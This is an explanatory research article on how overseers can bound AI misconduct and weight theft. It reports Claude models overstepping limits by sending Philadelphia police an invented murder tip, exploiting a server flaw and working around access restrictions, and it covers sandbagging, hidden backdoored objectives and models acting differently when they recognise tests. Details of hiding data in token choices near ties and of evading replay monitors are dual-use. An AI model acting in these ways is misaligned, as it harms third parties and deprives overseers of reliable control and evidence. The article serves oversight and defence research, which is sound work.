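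The most important thing about a message can be its effect. On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted an invented tip about an unsolved murder through a Philadelphia police form. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the model's task was to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. The model wrote that it recalled seeing someone "matching the description", although the site didn't include a description. A snapshot of Anthropic's computers would not have shown the change, because it was in the police department's inbox. The department's software flagged the tip as spam and nobody investigated it, but a more plausible tip might have led detectives to investigate an innocent person.

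Delayed effects are also hard to capture. If an agent persuades a manager to cancel a contract next spring, a snapshot taken this evening won't include the cancellation. Engineers could take another snapshot next summer, but by then many other things will have changed, and they won't be able to observe what the manager would have done without the agent.

A task's instructions can also have gaps. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the model's instructions forbade logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying things and submitting anything destructive, but "did not rule out form submissions". A program that checked the log against those rules could have failed to flag the false tip.

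### What Anthropic found in its own records

Anthropic's investigations in 2026 are the largest published attempt to use records in this way. The company first scanned about 141,000 transcripts of cyber evaluations in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet, and it reported three incidents on 30 July. In August, while gathering transcripts for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, it found a set that the scan had missed because the list of transcripts to search was incomplete. That set contained a fourth incident, which dated from January.

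The company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first pass flagged 9.2 million, or about 2%, for signs of internet access, such as public network addresses, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as serious.

Finding four out of four is encouraging, but it is weak evidence of how reliably the search detects such incidents. A search that caught only 47% of them would still catch all four about 5% of the time. All four also came from evaluations built by the same partner, so they are probably more alike than four randomly chosen incidents. An incident that left none of the expected signs of internet access would never have reached the second pass.

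The October report on unintended actions covers milder cases. Besides the false tip and the URL shorteners, Claude models exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, and worked around restrictions to get data that required a token or a fee. Anthropic describes the real-world impact of the cases found so far as minimal. Rijo (2026) explains in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* that most of the cases came from a review that began in July with cyber evaluations and later expanded to other runs with possible internet access. Anthropic has not finished the review and is still scanning a much larger set of lower-risk transcripts, its internal use of Claude, and the training environments with internet access.

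As Rijo points out, the report doesn't give the number of incidents, the number of transcripts reviewed, or the share of runs affected. Without those figures a reader can't calculate a residual bound, so the report is good evidence that such actions occur but almost no evidence of how rare they are. The UK AI Security Institute's tests of Claude Mythos 5 are easier to interpret. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the institute had deliberately allowed internet access, and that in 9 of 43 runs the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people or organisations. Because the list of runs is fixed, a reviewer can also make a negative claim about each of the other 34, provided the transcripts are complete.

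Philadelphia police called the delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable". A long delay is likely when developers record far more than they review. Anthropic acknowledged in August that it monitored some high-risk evaluations in real time but generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of transcripts afterwards. It has since turned off live internet access for all internal evaluations until it confirms that its new monitoring works.

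Published figures on oversight mostly measure how much somebody reviewed or flagged. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* describes an Anthropic study of customers' agents, in which 87% of tool calls for simple tasks had some form of human oversight, compared with 67% for complex ones. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of Anthropic's assessment of Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the company's monitoring found unauthorised data transfers in fewer than 0.0002% of completions, or one in 500,000. If the monitoring caught only half of them, the upper limit on the actual rate would be one in 250,000.

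In September 2026 Anthropic proposed that AI companies regularly publish how well they oversee their agents' actions, along with how much of their research AI performs and how they use their computing power. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes a first set of its own figures. The company also plans to give outside evaluators about the same access to its systems and data as its internal risk teams have. They could then compare the list of transcripts with the network counters and job records to look for runs missing from the list.

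## The view that recomputing outputs can bound what leaked

A network counter can show that a server sent out 40 terabytes last month, but not whether someone hid stolen data in the wording of the replies. Supporters of recomputation propose having a second, trusted machine recompute the replies. A language model's reply depends almost entirely on the weights, the prompt and the random numbers used to pick each word, so if the second machine can reproduce a reply, there was little room to hide anything in it.

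In 1973 the computer scientist Butler Lampson described the *confinement problem*, which is how to stop a program that handles confidential data from passing it on. He noted that a program could hide information in the bill for its services, or signal through what he called covert channels, such as how heavily it loaded the computer. An engineer can close some of these channels, but a server that sells answers has to send them, and they can carry hidden information too. Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, point out that the server's owner can monitor and slow this channel but can't completely close it.

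The overseer therefore has to replace "no weights left the server" with "no more than this much data could have left". This residual bound is useful because weights are so large. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen et al., 2025) gives the example of a 1-terabyte model on a system that sends out 1 terabyte a day. The whole model could leave in about a day if the replies could consist entirely of stolen data, but it would take at least 200 days if hidden data could make up at most 0.5% of the traffic. The delay gives the security team time to notice the theft, and a model that takes months or years to steal may be obsolete by the time the thief has all of it.

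### Replaying a reply

The simplest defence is to filter out strange-looking text, such as long strings of digits, or sentences that have a low probability under another language model. Rinberg and colleagues consider this a first line of defence that leaves a large gap, because a reply can carry hidden data and still read naturally.

Replay is much stricter. For each token, the model gives every item in its vocabulary a score. In one common method, the software then adds a random number to each score and picks the highest total. The random numbers are generated from a starting value, called the seed, so anyone with the seed can regenerate them. Suppose the model scores "fine" at 5.0 and "cold" at 4.6, and the seed adds 0.3 to the first and 1.1 to the second. The totals are 5.3 and 5.7, so an honest server picks "cold". If the server returned "fine" instead, a reader would find the word just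 as natural, but a replay would show that it was the wrong choice.

The system that Rinberg and colleagues propose works as follows:

1. A gateway between the server and the internet logs each prompt, reply and seed, and the version of the model.
2. An isolated verification server picks some of the replies at random, in a way the main server can't predict.
3. It runs a trusted copy of the model over the prompt and the reply together, which gives the scores at every position in one pass.
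4. It adds the random numbers from the seed, works out which token the sampler should have picked at each position, and compares that with the token in the reply.

A model can typically process text in a single pass three to ten times faster than it can write it token by token, so checking a reply takes less computing than producing it. The single pass also prevents one mismatch from invalidating the comparison of later tokens, because the verifier judges each token in the context of the reply the server actually sent.

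The verifier can detect a large theft by replaying a small sample. A terabyte a day is about 500 million messages of 2 kilobytes each. If a thief altered 1% of them, a verifier replaying one message in 4,000 would encounter about 1,250 altered ones a day. Replay also reveals ordinary faults, such as a server running with the wrong settings, so developers have a reason to install it even if they don't expect a theft.

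### How rounding noise sets the bound

If honest replays always matched exactly, a thief could not hide any information in the choice of tokens. In practice, replays differ slightly because of rounding, as repeated training runs do. The most common cause is that servers process requests in batches whose size varies with demand, and the batch size affects the order of the arithmetic. In a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its parts, a tiny difference can also change which parts process the token.

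This noise rarely matters when the two highest totals are 5.7 and 5.3. But when they are 5.700 and 5.699, a machine running the model correctly could output either token, so the verifier has to accept both. Rinberg and colleagues found that noise could change the choice for only about 2% of tokens.

If the verifier would accept *k* different tokens at some position, the choice among them can carry at most log₂ *k* bits of hidden data. That is zero bits for one acceptable token and one bit for two. In a reply of 1,000 tokens, with two acceptable tokens at 20 positions and only one everywhere else, a thief could hide at most 20 bits, an average of 0.02 bits per token. Without any check, each token chosen from a vocabulary of 50,000 could carry 15.6 bits. The limit holds however the thief encodes the data, since no code can carry more information than the available choices allow.

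The verifier can't know exactly which tokens noise could have produced, so it estimates how likely each one is and accepts those above a threshold. A stricter threshold leaves a thief fewer choices but flags more honest tokens. The estimate is imperfect, and on the model Qwen3-30B-A3B it gave about 0.1% of correctly chosen tokens the worst possible score. The team therefore added a second test based on the model's original scores. An unlikely token is "suspicious" if it still ranks near the top of those scores, and "dangerous" if it ranks lower. With the cutoff at rank eight, a suspicious token can carry at most about three bits.

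The team tested four open models with 3 to 30 billion parameters, using 500 prompts from real chatbot conversations. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, the method limited hidden data to less than 0.5% of the channel's capacity, which would slow a thief down more than 200-fold. The paper's abstract gives a false-alarm rate below 1% ("< 10⁻²") for this result, but its list of contributions gives 0.01% (10⁻² *per cent*). The lower figure is probably the intended one, because the team also gives about 0.01% when it describes the work elsewhere. The rate applies to single tokens, so at 1% nearly every honest reply of 500 tokens would contain a false alarm, compared with only about one in 20 at 0.01%.

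The 0.5% figure comes from ordinary prompts. Rinberg and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet knows how many near-ties a thief could produce by choosing prompts carefully. An overseer can partly allow for this by adding up the acceptable choices in the replies customers received, instead of relying on the average from an experiment.

Operators can also reduce the noise. They can fix the order of the arithmetic, which slows the server down, or have the server settle every near-tie between two tokens by a set rule, such as alphabetical order. The verifier would then usually know which of the two to expect.

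### Adding up weak evidence

A patient thief can keep each token's deviation within the range of normal noise, so that no single token looks alarming. Rinberg and colleagues let the operator decide how many suspicious tokens should trigger an investigation. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues tried the simplest rule, raising an alarm at the first dangerous token, and got a false alarm in at least 98% of honest runs of 250 replies. A false-alarm rate of 0.01% per token would produce about that result, because each run contains between 50,000 and 110,000 tokens.

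Their own test evaluates whole replies and accumulates evidence. For each of seven distances, it checks whether a reply contains a mismatch at a position where the two highest totals were at least that far apart. It uses several distances because a mismatch is stronger evidence when the gap is wider. In honest replies, 10% to 40% of tokens mismatched where the two totals were closest, but fewer than 0.1% did where the gap was widest.

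The operator first replays honest replies from a period when the server was trustworthy, and calculates a cautious upper limit, *q*, on the share of replies with such a mismatch. The test then places a bet for each distance. Each bet starts with evidence of 1, and after every reply the test multiplies the evidence by

1 + *λ*(*A* − *q*)

*A* is 1 if the reply contains such a mismatch and 0 if it doesn't, and *λ* is the size of the bet, which the test sets using only earlier replies. Suppose *q* is 10% and *λ* is 5. A reply with a mismatch multiplies the evidence by 5.5, and a reply without one halves it. If 10% of honest replies have a mismatch, the average multiplier is 0.1 × 5.5 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 1, so the evidence does not grow on average. But if five of the next six replies have one, the evidence rises to about 2,500.

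The test averages the seven bets and raises an alarm when the average reaches 200. Jean Ville proved that if evidence starts at 1 and doesn't grow on average, it has at most a 0.5% chance of reaching 200, however long the monitoring lasts. The stopping rule for testing AI systems before release uses the same principle, in the example of the gambler trying to turn one dollar into twenty. There is also a 0.5% chance that the operator set one of the limits too low, so the total chance of a false alarm is at most 1%.

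The team tried the test on four models in two settings. The easier setting has an intruder who doesn't know the seed and so can't tell which token the verifier expects. In the harder one, the intruder knows the seed and makes changes only at near-ties. For each combination of model and setting, the team drew 1,000 runs of 250 replies each from a pool of recorded replies.

| Model | Easier setting: median number of replies before the alarm | Harder setting: runs caught at the low, middle and high leak rates |
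|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 6 | 0%, 46%, 100% |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 10 | 0%, 0%, 2% |
| Qwen3-32B | 9 | 6%, 100%, 100% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 14 | 0%, 0%, 0% |

The test raised no false alarms in either setting. It caught every run in the easier one, but in six of the 12 harder cases it caught nothing within 250 replies. Developers therefore have good reason to keep the seed away from the part of the server that an intruder is most likely to control, for example by picking tokens on a separate machine. But an intruder who takes over the whole server may get the seed too.

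It did worst on OLMoE-1B-7B and Qwen3-30B-A3B, which are both mixture-of-experts models. Their honest replays had about three to four times as many mismatched tokens as those of the other two models, which made the intruder harder to detect. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues warn that four models aren't enough to show that the mixture-of-experts design is the cause.

More calibration might help, because the team set the limits for each model using only 125 replies. Even if none of the 125 contained a certain kind of mismatch, the sample was so small that the test still had to allow for it in up to 5.6% of honest replies. But the experiments processed one request at a time, without the changing batch sizes that cause most of the noise on a busy server. The false-alarm guarantee also holds only if customers keep sending similar prompts and the server's hardware and software stay the same. If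 an intruder was already present during calibration, the test would treat the theft as normal.

### What 0.03 bits per token allows

The highest leak rate that the test missed in every run was 0.0304 bits per token, on Qwen3-30B-A3B. At 0.03 bits per token, leaking a terabyte of weights (8 × 10¹² bits) would take about 2.7 × 10¹⁴ tokens, while leaking a 256-bit encryption key would take about 8,500.

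For a system that sends out a terabyte of text a day, or roughly 250 billion tokens at four bytes each, the times would be as follows if every reply carried hidden data:

| Stolen data | Tokens needed | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 256-bit key | 8,500 | 0.003 seconds |
| 1-megabyte document | 270 million | 1.5 minutes |
| 1-gigabyte database | 270 billion | 26 hours |
| 1-terabyte model | 270 trillion | 2.9 years |

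Suppose the developer could show that no reply last month carried more than 0.03 bits of hidden data per token. The system sent 7.5 trillion tokens in those 30 days, so at most 28 gigabytes could have leaked through them, which is less than 3% of the model. An overseer could reasonably treat that as evidence that nobody stole the model through the replies. But the experiment shows only that one kind of hidden message at this rate got past one test. Other kinds might carry more, so the experiment doesn't establish 0.03 bits per token as a limit.

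The same bound is too loose to protect a key, which would fit into 17 replies of 500 tokens. A verifier that replayed one message in 4,000 would have about a 0.4% chance of replaying any of the 17. Replaying every message wouldn't protect the key either, because in the experiment the 250 undetected replies from Qwen3-30B-A3B had room for about 2,100 bits, or eight keys. Developers do better to store keys on a different machine from the one that writes the replies, and to replace the keys often.

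### Proofs that an outsider can check

Replay requires a trusted copy of the weights, which developers won't hand to customers or to a foreign government. A cryptographic proof of inference would let an outsider check a reply without seeing the weights. The developer first publishes a *commitment*, which ties it to one set of weights without revealing them. Each reply comes with a proof that the committed model produced it.

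Random spot checks can test a calculation without repeating it. Much of a language model's computation is multiplying large tables of numbers. Suppose a server returns table *C* as the product of tables *A* and *B*, and all three have 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns. Repeating the multiplication in the usual way takes a billion small multiplications. A checker can instead pick a random list *r* of 1,000 numbers and test whether *A*(*Br*) equals *Cr*, which takes three million. If *C* is wrong anywhere, the two results will almost certainly differ. Proofs of inference use more elaborate checks that also keep the weights secret and cover the other steps of the calculation.

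In 2025 these proofs were far too slow for everyday use. Rinberg and colleagues reported that proving each token took hundreds to thousands of seconds for models on the scale of Llama 2. At 100 seconds per token, a 500-token reply would take about 14 hours to prove. noze's *Cryptographic proofs over inference* cites a 2025 preprint whose method needed 150 seconds per token for Llama-3 8B on a single processor core. In February 2026, *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* still described the best zero-knowledge methods as thousands of times slower than ordinary inference.

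Anthropic published a much faster prototype, FlashProve, in November 2026. The company had already publicly committed to building one, according to *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a page from the research organisation FAR.AI. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) gives results for Llama 4 Maverick, a 400-billion-parameter model. One H100 graphics processor can prove about 110 tokens a second. The proof for a 1,024-token request is 18.78 megabytes, and an ordinary processor can check it in about 17 seconds. Committing to the weights takes 39 minutes, but one commitment covers roughly 16 million requests.

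智东西's *17秒验明AI“真身”！Anthropic开源可证明推理系统，能抓模型调包* (2026), a Chinese technology report, compares this with VerInf, an earlier open-source system. VerInf took about 14.3 hours to produce a proof for 1,000 tokens of the same model, and about 17.7 hours to check the proof. The difference is partly due to hardware, because VerInf ran on a single small desktop machine.

Proving a reply with FlashProve still takes about 72 times as much graphics-processor time as producing it, and about 94 times at the heaviest load tested. At 72 times, a developer who proved a random 1% of replies would need 72% more computing power. That overhead might be acceptable for showing that a company generally serves the model it advertises, and Anthropic suggests that such proofs could also help verify compliance with limits on the pace of AI development. But a 1% sample is too small to rule out a single altered reply.

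The software also may not match the theory. Anthropic's team and its collaborators proved in Lean, a program for checking mathematics, that the protocol rejects false claims and keeps the weights secret. But Pogorelec notes that the paper, the Lean version and the running code are separate descriptions, and the team doesn't promise that they agree. The team does supply a slow verifier written in Lean as a reference, and the fast verifier gave the same answer on every test proof.

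To bound a leak, the proof has to cover the choice of tokens as well as the model's scores. If it showed only that the model *could* have written a reply, the server could pick any of a huge number of plausible replies and use that choice to carry hidden data. Rinberg and colleagues make the same objection to methods that compare only a model's internal activity. Someone other than the server should supply the seed, or the server could choose one that produced the reply it wanted.

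An operator worried about theft should check the proofs inside the data centre and send out only the replies. A proof that hides the weights has to contain random numbers chosen by the prover, and a dishonest prover could use those numbers to carry data. About 53,000 proofs, at 18.78 megabytes each, add up to a terabyte, while the corresponding replies would total about 0.2 gigabytes.

### A model that leaks on purpose

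Replay checks whether the server's output matches the model's, so it can't reveal a fault in the model itself. Suppose a model has a backdoor that makes it reveal part of a confidential document. The trusted machine has the same weights and receives the same prompt, so it produces the same reply, token for token. A cryptographic proof of that reply would be valid too. Rinberg and colleagues explicitly exclude this kind of case: their scheme doesn't protect against a model that reveals its own weights as "intended behavior". If an evaluator has tested the committed weights, a proof can show that customers are getting the same model, but that model will still contain any backdoor the evaluator missed.

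A competitor can also copy some of a model's abilities without obtaining any of its weights, by training another model on a large collection of its honest replies. A bound on hidden data doesn't limit this kind of copying, because honest replies contain no hidden data.

The bound covers only the text of the replies. Rinberg and colleagues assume that nobody physically removes a disk or signals through the timing of messages, and that every outgoing message answers a recorded prompt. They also rely on a tamper-evident log and an honest verification server. Because an intruder who has broken into the main server may also try to break into the verifier, the researchers suggest keeping the verifier almost entirely disconnected from other machines, or running it on code saved before the break-in. Both are easier to do for the verifier than for the main server, because the verifier handles only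 a small share of the traffic and customers aren't waiting for its results.

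## Dispute: whether a search keeps its power against deliberate concealment

Researchers measure how well a search finds hidden behaviour by planting some and counting how much the search catches. Optimists expect the result to carry over to real cases, because a model has to learn any hidden behaviour in training, which leaves traces. Sceptics reply that someone deliberately concealing behaviour will hide it more carefully than researchers building a test set. Cryptographers have proved that undetectable backdoors exist in some special kinds of network, but this dispute is about the models people use, for which the evidence is experimental.

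Suppose a scan catches 90% of backdoors like the planted ones but only 30% of those that somebody has hidden well. An auditor scans 1,000 models, of which 100 have a backdoor, and half of those are well hidden. The scan catches 45 of the ordinary backdoors and 15 of the well-hidden ones. That leaves 940 models that look clean, 40 of which have a backdoor. The result changes with the assumed mixture:

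| Share of backdoors that are well hidden | Overall detection power | Chance of a backdoor after a clean scan |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 1.1% |
| A quarter | 75% | 2.7% |
| Half | 60% | 4.3% |
| Three quarters | 45% | 5.8% |
| All | 30% | 7.2% |

Two auditors who agree on both detection rates can still reach conclusions that differ by a factor of more than six if they assume different mixtures of concealed and unconcealed events, and they can't determine from a clean scan which mixture is right.

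In the half-and-half case, 35 of the 40 missed backdoors are well hidden. Raising the scan's success on ordinary backdoors from 90% to 99% would therefore lower the 4.3% figure only to 3.8%, while raising its success on well-hidden ones from 30% to 60% would lower it to 2.7%.

### Microsoft's scanner

Some of the optimists' best evidence comes from Microsoft. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, found that backdoored models tend to memorise the training examples that taught them the backdoor. Their scanner exploits this in four steps:

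1. It gives the model only the formatting markers that normally come before a user's message, under 510 different sampling settings. The model often responds by writing out memorised text.
2. It looks for strings that recur in this text.
3. It tries pieces of these strings as triggers. A piece scores well if the model processes it almost separately from the rest of the prompt, if the reply becomes more predictable, and if the reply differs from the usual one.
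4. It checks whether any of the ten best candidates sharply changes the model's behaviour.

The team tested 47 backdoored models with 270 million to 14 billion weights. The scanner detected 36 of the 41 that repeated a fixed sentence when triggered, and five of the six that wrote insecure code. Most misses happened because the trigger didn't appear among the recurring strings or didn't reach the top ten. The scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but a scanner with a 20% false-alarm rate would have about a 5% chance of passing all 13.

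The scanner doesn't need the trigger as an input, but its last step needs a measure of bad behaviour. The team wrote one measure for fixed replies and another for insecure code. They planted the same backdoor in 39 of the 41 fixed-reply models, so the detection rate of 88% shows how well the scanner works across different models and training methods, but is little evidence of how well it works on different backdoors.

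Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that their study does not cover triggers that depend on context, and that an attacker could adapt to the scanner. In its announcement, Microsoft adds that the scanner needs the model's files, works best when a trigger produces a fixed reply, and is no "silver bullet".

### How scanners do on other people's backdoors

Bullwinkel and colleagues also ran two earlier scanners on their own models, and both did worse than their inventors had reported. One, ICLScan, found none of the backdoors in six versions of one small model and a third of those in 12 versions of another.

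Other researchers tried the first step of Microsoft's method on a backdoor of their own, which responds to users who sound obsessed with Harry Potter. According to *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026), only one of the 512 passages the model wrote was related to the backdoor, and that passage would not have triggered it. The researchers used a single sampling setting, so the complete scanner might have done better. In *Discovering Backdoor Triggers*, a method that works backwards from the model's internal activity reconstructed the triggers of toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

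Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) ran a larger comparison and gave the searchers more help. For *ToxScreen*, a benchmark prepared for a workshop at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), they built about 800 backdoored models. The backdoors made the models comply with harmful requests, label dangerous messages as safe, write in a hostile tone, or disparage a particular person. The searchers had the weights and knew which behaviour to look for, but didn't have the training data or a clean copy of the model.

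Three methods that gradually adjust a prompt to bring out the behaviour never recovered a planted trigger. They instead found jailbreaks, prompts that get around a model's safety training whether or not it has a backdoor. A simpler method tried about 24,000 random tokens and ranked them by how often they produced the behaviour. The planted trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and backdoor, and in the top three in 17. But the researchers had added the trigger to the list, so the result shows that a searcher who tries the trigger will often recognise it, not that a searcher would try it.

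Even then, the ranking sometimes failed. In one version of Qwen3-4B, 344 other candidates produced the behaviour more often than the trigger did. In another, the trigger ranked first, but 97% of random tokens had the same effect, so the ranking did not distinguish it from them. Hughes and colleagues consider the backdoor against a particular person the stealthiest, because the trigger is a mention of that person and an auditor would have to guess who it was.

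Some of their results support the optimists. Planting a backdoor often had side effects, such as making a model unusually easy to jailbreak or shifting its score on a test of truthfulness by up to 10 percentage points. When the team tried to make the backdoors less conspicuous, those meant to stop a model from refusing harmful requests worked only about 9% of the time, down from 39%, and some models lost much of their general ability. The hostile-tone backdoors mostly survived in the smaller models. Concealing a backdoor can therefore weaken it or damage the model, although a more skilled attacker might avoid some of these effects.

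In a post on the forum LessWrong, Hughes and colleagues argue that a defender must know what the attacker wants. A model that switches to Spanish when a prompt begins with "Respond Spanish:" works much like a backdoored one, so a search for all such behaviours would turn up countless harmless ones. They also doubt that anyone would deploy models as damaged as their own. If they are right about that, a method that fails on these backdoors will probably fail on better ones too, but success on these is much weaker evidence that a method would work on better ones.

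### Looking for hidden aims

In a 2025 Anthropic exercise, four teams looked for an objective that colleagues had trained into a model. The objective was to get high scores from the system that graded the model's answers, including by exploiting that system's mistakes. The teams knew that something was wrong with the model but not what. The three teams with access to the weights and training data found the objective, while the fourth, which could only send prompts, did not. This suggests that access matters a great deal, but the exercise involved only one model.

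A team cannot repeat such an exercise once it knows the answer, so Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) used an AI investigator, built on the small model Claude Haiku 4.5, and 56 target models in *AuditBench*. They gave each target one of 14 behaviours, such as constant flattery, invented citations, or a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests. They planted each behaviour in two ways and used two methods to train the targets not to confess. The investigator knew that each target had a planted behaviour but not which one. It succeeded if any of its ten final guesses was right.

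The success rate depended heavily on how the researchers had made the target. Averaged over all the tools, it was 51.3% for the easiest group and 22.2% for the hardest. With the best tool, which had another model write many varied texts for the target to continue, the investigator succeeded in 86.6% of its runs on the easiest group. On the hardest group, no tool improved on ordinary conversation by more than 2.1 percentage points, and nine of the 12 made the results worse.

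Both groups had the same 14 behaviours, so the difference in training caused the entire drop. An engineer who tested the best tool only on the easiest group would have reported a detection power of 87% and badly overestimated its power on the others. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that benchmarks built around one kind of training can create "false confidence" in tools that fail on harder targets.

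The investigator reliably noticed behaviours that appear in ordinary replies, such as flattery, but did worse on those that appear only in particular settings. In one group, ordinary conversation exposed a model's opposition to AI regulation in only one of 16 runs, and adding a sparse autoencoder raised this to eight. Ordinary conversation rarely exposed a model that gave only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers, and none of the tools for reading the model's internals helped. Sometimes the investigator had the evidence and didn't use it. For a model that cheated on programming tests, an autoencoder pointed to programming contests, but the investigator asked generic questions about puzzles and code.

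AuditBench measures how often an investigator identifies a behaviour that is present. All 56 targets have one, and the investigator has to make ten guesses each time, so the benchmark can't show how often the investigator would wrongly flag a clean model. An auditor would also need that figure before relying on a clean result.

### Models that underperform on purpose

The UK AI Security Institute included clean models in its own exercise. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) tested whether auditors could detect sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs below its ability. A developer might need to rule out sandbagging before saying that a model lacks a dangerous skill.

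One team prepared five models, two of which were sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming. Another team had 160 person-hours to find the sandbagging models. The searchers knew they were looking for sandbagging, and had the test results, the weights and a weaker model they could trust. But they couldn't train the models at first.

They judged only one of the five correctly. They caught one sandbagging model, Oak, but missed the other, Cedar, whose mistakes looked like those of an honestly weaker model. They were also more than 90% confident that each of the three honest models was sandbagging. They wrote that they were confident that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar". At these rates, passing the search would make a model more likely to be a sandbagger, but five models are too few to estimate the rates reliably.

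In a second round, the searchers had another 80 person-hours and could train the models. They caught Cedar and cleared one of the honest models, but now wrongly cleared Oak, for a score of two out of five. Oak underperformed only on hacking challenges in which it could use software tools, and the searchers ran out of time before training it on one. Taylor and colleagues later found that such training would probably have exposed it.

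Training on a single correct answer from the relevant test restored both sandbagging models to full performance. It sometimes improved the honest models too, so an improvement didn't prove that a model had been sandbagging. A developer who only wants to know what a model can do may therefore be better off training it this way than trying to find out whether it was sandbagging.

The exercise was harder than real life because the team that made the models designed them to fool the searchers, but easier because the rules forbade that team from training the models against tools that read their internal activity. The searchers did better in an earlier trial, in which the team made little effort to hide the sandbagging. Ordinary testing mostly worked there, although the searchers still missed one sandbagging model.

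### When the model recognises the test

Even a model that nobody has tampered with can behave differently when it recognises a test. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of real conversations, recognises 90% of tests, and always behaves well in the tests it recognises. It will misbehave in only 0.1% of test conversations. A run of 3,000 tests then has about a 5% chance of finding no misbehaviour, in which case the rule of three would put the upper limit on the misbehaviour rate at 0.1%, a tenth of the true rate in real conversations.

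*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well 12 models can tell tests from real use by asking them to classify 413 test transcripts and 333 real ones. A model's score is the chance that it rates a test transcript as more test-like than a real one, so guessing scores 0.5. The scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than its predecessors.

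The scores partly reflect writing style. Every group of models rated real conversations written by Claude as less test-like than those written by other companies' models, and the difference persisted when other models rewrote the last few messages. The benchmark also measures only how well a model can identify tests when asked, not whether it would notice one unprompted or change its behaviour.

The evidence is mixed. In *SayDo* (2026), a benchmark in which models control simulated robots, the models' visible reasoning suggested that they suspected a test in 19% of hazardous single-turn episodes and 6% of longer ones. One model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, acted unsafely in 24% of the episodes in which it suspected a test and 39% of the others. Even if suspicion caused the whole difference, a model that was suspicious 19% of the time would have a measured rate of about 36% instead of 39%. But *SayDo*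 found no systematic influence of suspicion on outcomes. In one episode, the model wrote that it was probably in a simulated test whose "correct" answer might be to refuse, but carried out the unsafe instruction.

*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites mixed results on whether models' awareness of being tested affects their behaviour. When Abdelnabi and Salem changed this awareness internally, the models' behaviour also changed, though in different directions for different models. Knecht and colleagues inserted or deleted remarks about being tested in models' written reasoning, with little or no effect on the models' answers. One explanation is that such remarks don't reliably show what a model has recognised. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes six models whose internal activity differs between test prompts and real ones, regardless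 of what the models write.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 is still the clearest warning. Nobody had planted anything in it, yet its rate of misaligned behaviour rose from 0% when researchers partly suppressed its recognition of tests. According to *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, an outside evaluator declined to assess a frontier model because the model's output so often mentioned being tested. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) calls this awareness "the blind spot of any behavioral instrument". A 0% rate on a test that the model can recognise is weak evidence unless it holds when researchers suppress that recognition or make the test more realistic.

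### What would settle it

Blind tests, in which one group hides behaviours and an unconnected group searches for them, would show how much of a search's detection power remains when behaviours are deliberately hidden. The trading firm Jane Street ran something close to this in 2026, when it challenged the public to find the triggers of three backdoored language models with 671 billion weights each. It supplied the weights and, according to *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models*, apparently used 20,000 hours of GPU time to plant the backdoors. Contestants knew that each model had a trigger but not what it was or what it did.

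*My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge*, an entrant's account, reports that about 15 people found the backdoor in a smaller warm-up model. The trigger was the first 15 digits of pi, but any mention of pi often activated the backdoor. Three people fully solved the first large model, whose trigger was a starting position in the Game of Life, a mathematical simulation run on a grid. Nobody fully identified the backdoor in either of the other two. *looking for backdoors in jane street llms 1* describes partial progress made by examining the weights after prompting had failed.

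A contest doesn't measure the detection power of any one method, since the entrants tried many and mostly didn't report the failures. A better test would have several independent groups make the models, using different kinds of training and including some clean models. The searchers would commit to a verdict on each model before learning which ones had backdoors. Even a small test could distinguish the two detection rates in the worked example. With ten well-hidden backdoors, a search with 90% power would find at least seven about 99% of the time, while one with 30% power would do so only about 1% of the time.

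Blind tests still depend on how well the makers hide things, so the sceptics would also want real cases. Developers could keep every model they release, along with the results of the scans it passed. If someone later discovered a hidden behaviour in one of them, investigators could check whether the scans missed it and run newer scans on the same weights. After enough discoveries, auditors could compare the rate at which scans catch real hidden behaviours with the rate for planted ones. The comparison would probably still overstate how well the scans work, because it would leave out every hidden behaviour that nobody discovered.

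## Dispute: what the system's own account is worth

An overseer can also ask an AI system whether it did anything outside its task. Some people give the answer no weight when the system is under suspicion, because a system that deleted a colleague's files and is hiding it will deny it, just as an innocent one would. Others point to a result from the 1980s, which shows that a prover can convince an overseer of a true negative claim even when the prover is far cleverer than the overseer and might be lying. The sceptics accept the result because it is a theorem, but they doubt that anyone can arrange an agent's report on its own conduct in the same way.

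### Why absence is harder to certify

Suppose an overseer wants to know whether any input of up to 100 characters makes a program print a password. If one does, the prover can supply it and the overseer can confirm it by running the program once, but if none does, the prover has no single input that would show this.

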